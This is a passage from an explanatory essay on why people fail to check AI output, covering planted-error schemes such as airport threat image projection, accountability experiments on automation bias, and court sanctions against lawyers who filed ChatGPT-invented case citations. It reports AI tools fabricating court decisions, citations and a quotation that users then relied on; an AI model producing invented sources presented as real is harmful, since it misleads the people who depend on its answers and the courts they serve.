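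Students in these experiments almost never reported a letter that wasn't there, but a T is unmistakable once someone sees it. Recognising an error in medical advice or computer code often takes judgement, so people who look harder for errors there could raise more false alarms.

### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports already plant false targets in real work. In threat image projection, software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. It works as follows:

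1. The software selects a bag and adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to its image.
2. The screener examines the image as usual and decides whether it contains a threat.
3. If the screener reports the false threat, a message immediately explains that it was a test. If they miss it, a message tells them so.
4. The software records the result, and managers use the record to find screeners who need more training.

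This combines several remedies. Screeners see more targets, get feedback when the software has the correct answer, and are accountable for their results. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training.

Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and this comparison can't separate the effect of seeing more threats from that of feedback or the possibility of retraining.

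Test cases may be no better than other uses of the same staff. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them to simulated breast screening did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

An easier alternative is to show people an automated aid's failures during training. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with a simulated industrial process and an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but the training did not guarantee that they would catch a wrong diagnosis.

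Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a similar simulation with 24 people and a different kind of failure. During training, some participants saw the aid fail to raise an alarm, while others were only told that this could happen. Those who had seen the failure later made fewer omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid doesn't flag it. But they made no fewer commission errors, in which people follow the aid's wrong advice, and they checked its diagnoses no more carefully. Similarly, Becker and colleagues' students improved only at finding the kind of letter they had seen planted.

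A few failures may still change behaviour a lot. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures influenced people more than good experiences with an aid did. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Both can be true if training makes people check more without making them check everything. A trainee who then sees hundreds of correct answers also has good reason to start checking less again. Planting errors throughout the job might prevent this.

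### How many planted errors would be enough?

Let e be the AI's error rate and t the share of all reviewed cases that should contain an error. If every planted case contains one, the share of cases that must be planted is

(t − e)/(1 − e)

| AI error rate | Planted share needed for 10% of cases to contain an error | Planted share needed for 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 17% |
| 1% | 9% | 24% |
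| 0.1% | 10% | 25% |

Becker and colleagues' first experiment with scattered test cases added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays. This matches the 17% figure, and it raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Aiming for 10% would take fewer planted cases, but their students still missed about 30% of letters that each appeared in 10% of displays. A reasonable first guess is therefore that between a tenth and a quarter of cases would have to be planted. The experiments used simple letters and short sessions, so the right share for reviewing AI output could be quite different.

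Planting errors this often adds a lot of work. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, an employer would have to add about 320 planted cases to every 1,000 real ones for 25% of all cases to contain errors. If this raised the share of errors that reviewers caught by eight percentage points, roughly as it did for the frequently planted letters, they would catch 0.8 more of the ten errors in the real cases. The employer would need about 400 extra reviews to catch each additional error, or more than 4,000 if the AI were wrong 0.1% of the time.

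False alarms could also cancel the gain, and the better the AI, the fewer it would take. The AI is right on the other 990 of those 1,000 real cases, so team accuracy would fall if planted errors led reviewers to change even one more of those right answers to a wrong one. Planted errors might still be worthwhile in a pharmacy, where a missed error can kill someone and a false alarm may only delay a prescription.

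An employer needs far fewer planted cases if the aim is only to measure how well people check. If one case in 100 were planted, a reviewer would see 100 planted cases in 10,000. If they caught 70 of them, the employer could estimate their catch rate to within about nine percentage points either way. With an AI that is wrong 0.1% of the time, the same 10,000 cases would contain only about ten real errors, and the employer might never discover the ones the reviewer missed.

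Planted errors also make it possible to pay for checking. If 10% of cases contain an error and the planted ones count towards the worker's pay, a check is worth about 0.33 cents to the worker in the model, however accurate the AI is. Planted errors that don't affect pay or reputation may remind the worker that errors exist, but they don't provide this financial reason to check.

### Problems with planted errors

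Reviewers may recognise the planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because the image is flawed or the situation is implausible. A screener who learned to spot those flaws would score well on tests without getting better at finding real weapons, and the score would give managers false confidence.

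Realistic errors should be easier to create in text than in X-ray images. Shaw and Nave got tempting wrong answers from a chatbot just by requesting them in its hidden instructions. But requested errors may differ from those an AI makes by itself. It would probably be better to reuse real mistakes that reviewers or customers have already found, with the identifying details changed.

Even real past mistakes can't cover every kind of error. Becker and colleagues found no benefit for the letter that was never planted. A new version of an AI may make mistakes that its predecessor didn't, and an employer can't plant errors that nobody has noticed. Reviewers could become very good at catching familiar mistakes while missing the others as often as before. Planting many different kinds would help, but reviewers would then see each kind less often.

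Planted errors could also end up in the finished work. A projected gun exists only in an image, but a wrong dose planted in a real patient's prescription could harm the patient if the pharmacist misses it. It is safer to plant a whole fictional case, such as a prescription for a patient who doesn't exist, and have the software withdraw it after the pharmacist's decision. This is harder with a large computer program, where the reviewer may need to see the error in the real code around it. In that case, the employer could plant the error in a separate copy that nobody can release.

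## Does being answerable for the result make people check the AI?

Airport screeners have to answer for the planted threats they miss. Holding people accountable in this way might reduce overreliance on AI even without planted errors. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors, so making people responsible for the result seems worth trying.

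Accountability has helped in some experiments. Students who had to answer for their accuracy caught more of an automated aid's mistakes. But professional pilots did not clearly improve when researchers made them accountable. In one experiment, people who expected someone to review their use of AI became less accurate because they rejected good advice. The effect seems to depend on what people have to answer for and which mistakes are easiest to excuse.

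### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on accountability, most of it not about automation. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect the audience to judge how they reached their decision. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, knows something about the subject and has a legitimate reason to ask for a justification.

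These conditions matter because people who know what their audience believes can often just agree with it, which is easier than thinking harder. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their views either moved towards the listener's position or thought about the subject in a more complex way. Similarly, Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found that accountability could lead advertising professionals in a simulated meeting to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate.

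Timing matters for a similar reason. A pharmacist who knows in advance that they will have to explain an approval can look for problems before giving it. If they find out only afterwards, they may put their effort into defending the decision.

Workplaces that use AI often don't meet the condition that the audience's views are unknown. A manager who chose the software, praised it to the staff and tracks how often they use it has made their opinion fairly clear. Staff who answer to that manager have some reason to agree with the software, whatever they think of its advice.

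In another of Tetlock's 1983 experiments, accountable people gave less weight to the information they received first. AI advice is often the first thing a person sees, so accountability might help them treat it as one piece of evidence among several.

### Answering for the result or the process

Outcome accountability means people answer for whether their decision turned out well, while process accountability means they answer for how they made it. For example, a pharmacist under outcome accountability has to explain a prescription that harmed someone. Under process accountability, they might have to show how they checked any prescription, even one that caused no harm.

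The accept-or-solve model shows why this could matter with AI. The worker in it is right 85% of the time when solving a case alone and accepts any advice that is at least 68% reliable. Suppose each error that comes to light also leads to an unpleasant conversation, which the worker would pay 12 cents to avoid. If every error comes to light, the worker accepts only advice that is at least 79% reliable. If one error in ten does, the threshold rises only to 71%. In ordinary work, most errors may never reach the person who approved them.

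Suppose the manager instead examines one case in ten, whether or not the answer was right, and has the same conversation with a worker who accepted the advice without doing the work. This adds 1.2 cents to the average cost of accepting, which is more than the 1 cent of effort that accepting saves. The threshold rises to about 88%. Process accountability therefore has a stronger effect here, and it doesn't weaken as the AI's errors become rarer. But it goes slightly too far, because the worker will reject advice that is 87% reliable and do the work themselves with 85% reliability.

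The experimental evidence for process accountability, which requires people to justify how they reach a judgment, is mixed. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) summarizes earlier research in which judging people by their results usually seemed to have harmful side effects, while judging their process could help. People who have to justify their process use more information, although some of it is irrelevant. In a 2011 study by Langhe and colleagues, process accountability improved accuracy only on tasks where people could work out an answer by weighing several pieces of evidence, not on tasks that people may solve by remembering similar cases.

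Hoffmann and colleagues tested this more closely. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. Each person made 250 estimates and saw the correct value after each one. One group also had to justify 20 of these estimates, chosen at random, so that another person could reproduce them, and had a better chance of winning a €50 voucher if that person came close. A second group stated how much each feature had contributed, and a third group did neither.

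Justifying the estimates made no clear difference to accuracy or to the strategy people used. The data were about five times as likely if the three groups were equally accurate as if they differed. Most people solved this task by remembering earlier bugs, so one might not expect process accountability to help. But justification also didn't help in Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment, where the task did reward weighing the evidence. It only made people less confident in the estimates they had to justify.

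Participants in these experiments already earned money for accuracy and got feedback after every estimate in training, so accountability may have had little to add. They also explained themselves to a stranger who had no power over them. Answering to a boss could therefore still have an effect, but the results suggest that writing a justification alone doesn't improve a judgement.

### The flight-simulator experiments

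The best evidence that accountability reduces automation bias comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). Students did a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid and accurate instruments.

Some students were accountable for their overall performance and some for the accuracy of their decisions. Others were accountable only for how quickly they responded or how well they kept a symbol on a moving target, and a comparison group was not accountable at all. Students accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission errors and fewer commission errors.

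Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit. A student who will have to explain their tracking score has a reason to watch the target and may have less attention left for the gauges. An employer who holds reviewers accountable mainly for how many cases they finish could likewise draw their attention away from checking the AI.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They thought commission errors came partly from not considering other information and partly from a belief that the aid's judgement was better, a belief that resembles the strong form of automation bias. Accountability reduced commission errors too, which is encouraging because bonuses did little to help fact-checkers who had seen an AI's wrong verdict.

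Students who decided to check the aid could easily find its errors, though, because the evidence was on the same screen and reading a gauge takes a moment and no special knowledge. Accountability would probably help less when a reviewer has to recognise a subtle mistake in a legal argument or a computer program.

Professional pilots did not show the same benefit. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes paired experiments in which students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. In the experiment with commercial pilots, published in full in 1998, the researchers held only some of the pilots accountable. Accountability made no significant difference to their performance.

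The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found the same link among students. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also relied on how accountable people felt.

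This link is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel answerable for the flight and check the instruments, without either causing the other. Checking could also make pilots feel accountable, since those who have just verified the automation have good reason to describe themselves that way. The researchers looked for the link only after the planned comparison had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

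The planned comparison might have failed because all the pilots already felt accountable. Pilots answer for their passengers' safety at work, so being told by a researcher that they are accountable may add little. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) note in *Check the box!* that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported a similar problem with experiments in general, where participants expect to be evaluated even if nobody tells them they will be. If the "non-accountable" group feels accountable too, an experiment will underestimate the effect of accountability.

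When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to remember warning signs that they would have expected to see but that never appeared in the simulation. This is a problem for process accountability, because a sincere explanation can include checks that never happened. A record of which screens the person opened would be better evidence than their own account.

### Later experiments with students

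Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, asked 52 students to identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. In half of the conditions, the students were held accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors than those with the better one, but only when they were not held accountable.

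This result is what one would expect if accountable students checked the weaker aid more carefully. That would be useful to know, because it would mean that accountability helps most where the advice is worst. But if the four groups were equal in size, each had only 13 students. Comparing two groups that small can reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a real difference among the accountable students.

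Kupfer and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment and found no benefit. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants chose the best five of ten applicants with help from a dashboard that scored every applicant. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it didn't recognise their degree. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles.

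Everyone read basic instructions. One group also read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check the dashboard's assessment. Another read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision, that they had to verify the assessment, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
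|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed profile pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (out of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check somewhat more, but the notice of responsibility had no clear effect. Neither improved people's choices, but those who read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than those with basic instructions did.

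Participants in every group averaged more than four right choices out of five, so they had little room to improve. The groups were also small. The responsibility group opened about two more detailed profile pages than the comparison group on the first job, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from four fewer to eight more. Across the whole experiment, people who opened more profile pages chose better applicants, so extra checking may have helped those who did it.

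This accountability met several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Participants knew about it beforehand, had no obvious way to know the questioner's views, and expected questions about their reasoning. They also reported checking the dashboard because they felt responsible, scoring 3.5 out of 5 on this question compared with 2.6 in the comparison group. If that answer is accurate, people can feel more responsible without checking much more, which is a reason to be cautious about the correlation among pilots. But the question named the data-protection law, which only the responsibility group had read about, so the difference may partly reflect what people remembered from their instructions.

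### When following the AI is easier to defend

Accountability encourages people to make decisions they can defend. If a wrong decision is easier to defend when the AI recommended it, accountability could increase overreliance.

Suppose the worker in the accept-or-solve model would give up 12 cents to avoid the conversation that follows a mistake of their own, but only 4 cents if the mistake came from the AI, because they can say they followed the system. They will then accept advice that is at least 63% reliable. With no accountability they required 68%, so making them answerable has made them less careful about the AI's errors. If they would give up 12 cents to avoid the conversation after either kind of mistake, they would require 79%.

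Workplaces can unintentionally make rejecting an AI's advice take more effort than accepting it, whether or not the advice is right. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI, describes organisations that expected staff to treat the system's recommendation as the starting point for their decisions. One participant said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where the person agreed with the AI, would remove the extra effort of disagreeing.

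Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found signs that people turn to algorithms when they have to justify themselves. Participants estimated a house's value, saw an estimate from an algorithm or a human estate agent, and could then revise their own. Some were deciding whether to sell the house. Others were reporting its value on a business loan application, where someone else would review the figure.

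The experiment measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first says $200,000, sees advice of $240,000 and settles on $230,000 has moved three-quarters of the way to the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they gave the algorithm more weight if they were reporting the value than if they were deciding whether to sell. In another experiment, Aghazadeh and colleagues told some people to aim for objectivity and others for accuracy. Those aiming for objectivity had a stronger preference for the algorithm over the human, which suggests that people value algorithms partly for making a decision look impartial.

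Telling people that an adviser's accuracy was high but imperfect increased the weight they gave to a human adviser in both situations. It also increased the weight they gave to the algorithm, but less when they were reporting the value than when they were deciding whether to sell. People who expect scrutiny may pay more attention to the fact that an algorithm can be wrong. The experiment measured the weight people gave to advice, so it can't show whether their decisions improved. It also can't isolate the effect of accountability, because applying for a loan differs from selling a house in other ways.

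Evidence from courts also fits the idea of defensive reliance. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky. When a risk-scoring algorithm recommended leniency, judges became about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected the recommendation to reduce the blame they would face if the defendant went on to commit a crime. The same motive can push people towards caution. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to overrule an AI that flagged a student as potentially suicidal, because of the possible liability. *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on medical liability, similarly concludes that following the machine looks like the legally safer choice for doctors.

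### Does the AI really take the blame?

Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public would excuse a judge who followed an algorithm. In their first study, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused another crash and killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised either probation or prison, so the judge had either followed the advice or rejected it.

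Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, people blamed a judge who had agreed with the algorithm about 9% more, and one who had rejected its advice about 6% more. They also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Both increases were small and did not appear in a second study with new participants, so the algorithm's advice probably made little difference to how much people blamed the judge.

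The second study suggests that the more people generally trusted experts, the more they tended to blame the judge for rejecting the algorithm's advice. Some people also blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm, seemingly because they thought the judge had given up the duty to use their own judgement.

Punishment doesn't seem to depend much on whether the adviser was a machine either. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), 633 participants could pay to punish people who had followed or ignored advice about whether to act selfishly. The participants held people slightly less responsible for following a human's advice than for following an AI's, but did not punish them less.

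These results weaken the argument that following AI is a good way to avoid blame, but people may still believe that it is. Judges' behaviour depends on the blame they expect, and Albright's findings are about real judges. Workers also answer mainly to their managers, who may react differently from members of the public reading a short story. An employer who won't accept "the AI told me to" as an excuse could reduce defensive reliance by saying so before the work begins.

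### When the AI is better than the person

Accountability can also make people intervene too much. If an AI is more accurate than the person using it, that person may do best by accepting nearly everything it recommends. That can feel like doing nothing, and may look that way to a manager.

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied this with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair played a factory inspector and decided whether items were defective, based on the height of a rectangle and a red or green signal from an alert system. The other student watched. Judging by the rectangle alone, a student could expect to be right about 69% of the time at best. Each pair used two alert systems, one that was equally accurate and one that was right 87% of the time.

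Douer and Meyer measured the person's contribution as

responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's decision and Y is the alert. H(X) measures how uncertain the decision is to someone who hasn't seen the alert, and H(X | Y) measures how much of that uncertainty is left once they have. If the person always follows the alert, nothing is left and the score is 0. If their decisions have nothing to do with the alert, the score is 1. For someone who used the systems as well as possible, the score would be 69% with the weaker system and 12% with the better one.

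Students contributed much less to the decisions when they had the better system. But observers didn't allow enough for how good each system was when they judged the inspector's responsibility. In earlier research on a factory control room, Douer and colleagues found that managers also held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. An operator who correctly trusts a very good system will sometimes follow it into an error, and a manager who sees only that error may conclude that the operator was careless.

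Douer and Meyer warn that users who contribute little may interfere more than they should. They did not vary accountability, so their experiment can't show that accountability causes this interference. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, provides more direct evidence. He asked 220 people to identify blurred photographs by choosing from 16 categories. After each choice, they saw the AI's answer and could switch to it. He told them, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time, and they could earn a $5 bonus only by being right on a randomly chosen photograph.

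All participants knew they would have a short video call with a researcher to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half also knew that, on the call, the researcher would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The review did not affect their pay, and Almog described it in neutral language.

| | Call about the bonus only | Call also reviewing AI use |
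|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all photographs | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Right after seeing the AI's answer | 80.9% | 78.2% |

People who expected the review used the AI less and got fewer photographs right than those who didn't. For every ten times they avoided switching to the AI's answer, they lost about six right answers. They didn't spend longer deciding whether to switch, so they seem to have rejected more advice without examining it more carefully. Both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

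The loss of 2.7 percentage points is small, but participants were under little pressure. They were anonymous and would never meet the researcher again. A worker who answers to the same manager every week might react more strongly. The effect seems to have come mainly from participants who were not white, whose use of the AI fell by about ten points more than that of white participants. Almog treats this finding as exploratory, and it is based on fewer than 90 people, but it raises the possibility that monitoring AI use would put some employees at a disadvantage.

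Almog's participants answered for how much they used the AI, while the successful students in the flight simulator answered for their accuracy or overall performance. This may explain why accountability had opposite effects. People who expect a review of their AI use can look better by rejecting advice, whether or not it is right, but rejecting good advice doesn't help people who expect a review of their accuracy. The tasks also differed. The students could find the aid's errors by checking a gauge, while people looking at a blurred photograph could not make it clearer by trying harder.

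Accountability can change how people work with a machine without clearly improving their combined performance. Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared, in their own scores and in their partner's scores, but there was no clear difference in the combined score.

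None of these experiments tested whether accountable people are better at checking a chatbot's answers, or separated the parts of accountability, such as taking the blame for an error and knowing that someone is watching. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered a trial that aims to separate these parts and is due to run until December 2027. In the first experiment, participants forecast demand for products with help from an AI tool. Some learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others learn that a separate analytics team is responsible. A second experiment will vary who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Each experiment will have about 400 participants and will measure how accurate their forecasts are and how much they rely on the tool.

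## What happens where people already answer for AI errors at work?

Lawyers in US federal courts keep filing citations to cases that AI has invented, even though they face stronger accountability than any of these experiments imposed and can easily look up whether a case exists. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. They can't pass this duty to a colleague, and a judge who finds that they neglected it can fine them or refer them for discipline.

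### Mata v. Avianca

In the first well-known example, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a response, which cited several court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz couldn't practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the response in March 2023.

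According to Judge Castel in *Mata v. Avianca*, LoDuca read the response for flow and grammar but looked up none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Schwartz searched for the full text of one decision and couldn't find it, but relied on it anyway. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. This resembles the strong form of automation bias.

Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, the two lawyers submitted more text generated by ChatGPT. In June 2023, Castel fined them and their firm a total of $5,000. He found that they had acted in bad faith and wrote that things would look quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

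### Recorded cases and penalties

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. That is about five new entries a day, although some may be older decisions that he found late.

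The United States accounts for 1,492 of the October entries. Most involve people representing themselves, but 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill counted four such entries from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Penalties vary widely:

| Decision | Penalty |
|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–26 | About $110,000 in fines and legal fees |
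| Oregon Court of Appeals, March 2026 | $10,000 for a brief with 15 invented cases |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | $2,500 per lawyer and a six-month suspension from that court |
| Ohio Supreme Court, November 2026 | Indefinite suspension, partly for other misconduct |

The judge in *Couvrette* called the case "a notorious outlier", the ABA Journal reported. Only 158 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers record a sum of money, and the median is $3,000. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116. The Oregon Court of Appeals has a schedule of fines of $500 to $1,000 for each invented citation, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*, but it reduced the fine in that case because of the lawyer's poor health.

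Some penalties also go unpaid. When a federal court asked the Ohio lawyer for copies of four cases, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that included none of them, because the cases did not exist. The court fined her $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing the following March, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

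Courts often treat lawyers more leniently if they admit the problem quickly. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon firm that satisfied the court by promptly acknowledging two fake citations and taking steps to put things right. Leniency encourages honesty, which saves time, but it also means lighter consequences for a lawyer who skips checking citations and is willing to apologise if someone notices.

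### Five signatures and no check

A 2026 order by a federal court in Kansas, in *Lexos Media v. Overstock.com*, describes the checking procedure unusually well because the judge made all five lawyers who had signed a court filing explain what they did. The lawyers represented Lexos, which was suing the retailer Overstock over patents on changing how a website's cursor looks. Overstock had asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, and the lawyers had to respond.

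1. Sandeep Seth, who had practised law for over 30 years, wrote the response. He asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, and later asked it to play a judge and write an order in Lexos's favour. He said he had meant to check the results, but two members of his family were dying and he may have thought he had already done it.
2. Michael Doell, a junior lawyer at another firm, added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections. Nobody expected him to question the work of a much more senior lawyer.
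3. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, and Kenneth Kula, a senior colleague, never read the response. Kula was abroad on holiday when Lexos filed it.
4. David Cooper, a Kansas lawyer, had to sign because the others came from outside the state. He received the response on the day it was due and read all of it. No citation looked wrong to him, so he didn't look any up.

Apart from general references to the standard for expert evidence, every citation in the response came from ChatGPT, and the judge found a problem with each of these. Looking up even one would probably have exposed the problem. Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in their reply.

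Cooper read carefully and looked up anything suspicious. This had worked on an earlier filing, when he noticed that a citation was incomplete. But ChatGPT's invented citations had case names, volume numbers and page numbers like real ones, so he had no obvious reason to suspect them.

Only Seth knew that AI was involved. The other four relied too much on a colleague, so telling them how often ChatGPT makes mistakes might have changed nothing. Joe and Kula's firm had banned AI, but the ban didn't apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere, and it included no procedure for checking citations. When Seth promised never to use AI to find cases again, the judge said this wasn't enough because it didn't ensure he would verify his sources.

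The five signatures may even have made each lawyer feel less need to check. If each had a 30% chance of looking up a citation, independently of the others, there would have been an 83% chance that at least one did. But their decisions weren't independent, because the others all assumed Seth had done the work properly.

The judge fined Seth $5,000 and barred him from the case. Joe and Kula each had to pay $3,000, and Cooper $1,000, according to iTiger's *Judge fines lawyers $12,000 over AI-generated submissions in patent case*. Doell also broke the rule by signing, but the judge didn't fine him because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position".

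Other courts have disagreed about how much to expect of local lawyers like Cooper. An Oregon judge made one pay about $14,000 for failing to catch fake citations in an out-of-state colleague's motion (Keckley, 2026, *Out-Of-State Counsel's Fake Citations Cost Oregon Atty $14K*). But a Delaware judge fined two other lawyers $3,000 each and spared the local one, who said he had received the filing at the last minute (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). That may be fair to him, but local lawyers would have a better chance of catching mistakes if firms sent them documents earlier.

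A formal checking step can fail too. In April 2026, the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy court for AI-generated errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) describes two mandatory training modules and a manual with the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also had a procedure for reviewing citations, but the review missed the errors. It had to make about 40 corrections, some of them to human mistakes.

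### Do sanctions deter lawyers?

Charlotin's database shows that sanctions haven't stopped lawyers from filing invented citations. It can't show whether sanctions have made this less common, because the number of recorded cases depends on several things:

recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share containing invented material × share of those that a court addresses and the database records

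Recorded cases involving US lawyers rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, but we can't tell whether the risk per AI-assisted filing rose or fell, because we don't know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Assuming detection stayed the same, the risk fell by about a quarter if the number of these filings grew 20-fold, and rose about fivefold if the number only tripled.

Detection has probably changed as well. After so much publicity, opposing lawyers have more reason to look up each other's citations, and Charlotin has built an automatic checker. The database also leaves out fake citations that no court addressed and includes some warnings that led to no punishment. Vaquill also notes that the count is not a rate.

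The fines alone may be a weak deterrent. Suppose that checking a brief takes $600 worth of a lawyer's time, that an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented citation, and that half of these are caught. A $3,000 fine then adds only $150 to the average cost of skipping the check. Getting caught would have to cost the lawyer $12,000 before checking was worthwhile. Damage to the lawyer's reputation might well cost that much, but a lawyer who thinks the AI never invents cases won't take that risk into account.

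Lawyers would probably discover the risk quickly, but only if they checked the AI's answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Even at the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer. These errors are common enough to learn from, unlike the rare errors that reviewers face in some other jobs.

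To find out whether sanctions work, researchers could take a random sample of filings from each year and look up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. Software could do much of the checking. They would also need to know which lawyers had used AI, perhaps from confidential surveys. If one filing in 200 contained an invented case, they would need about 9,400 filings from each period to have a good chance of detecting a drop to one in 400.

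Even then, a fall might come from better AI rather than fear of punishment. A stronger test would compare courts that introduced tougher penalties with similar courts that didn't, before and after the change. The Oregon Court of Appeals' schedule of fines could allow one such comparison. Researchers could also follow sanctioned lawyers to see whether they repeat the mistake.

### A refund and a cancelled reward

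In other kinds of work, different people bear the consequences of an unchecked error. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee for a report to the country's employment department. The report, commissioned for about A$440,000, reviewed a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to publications that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a GPT-4o system, and the department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

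A partial refund penalizes a bad result only if someone notices it. In this case, an outside reader who knew the subject well found the errors. Few reports get that kind of attention, so a consultancy may save more by not checking references than it loses in refunds. The publicity probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did.

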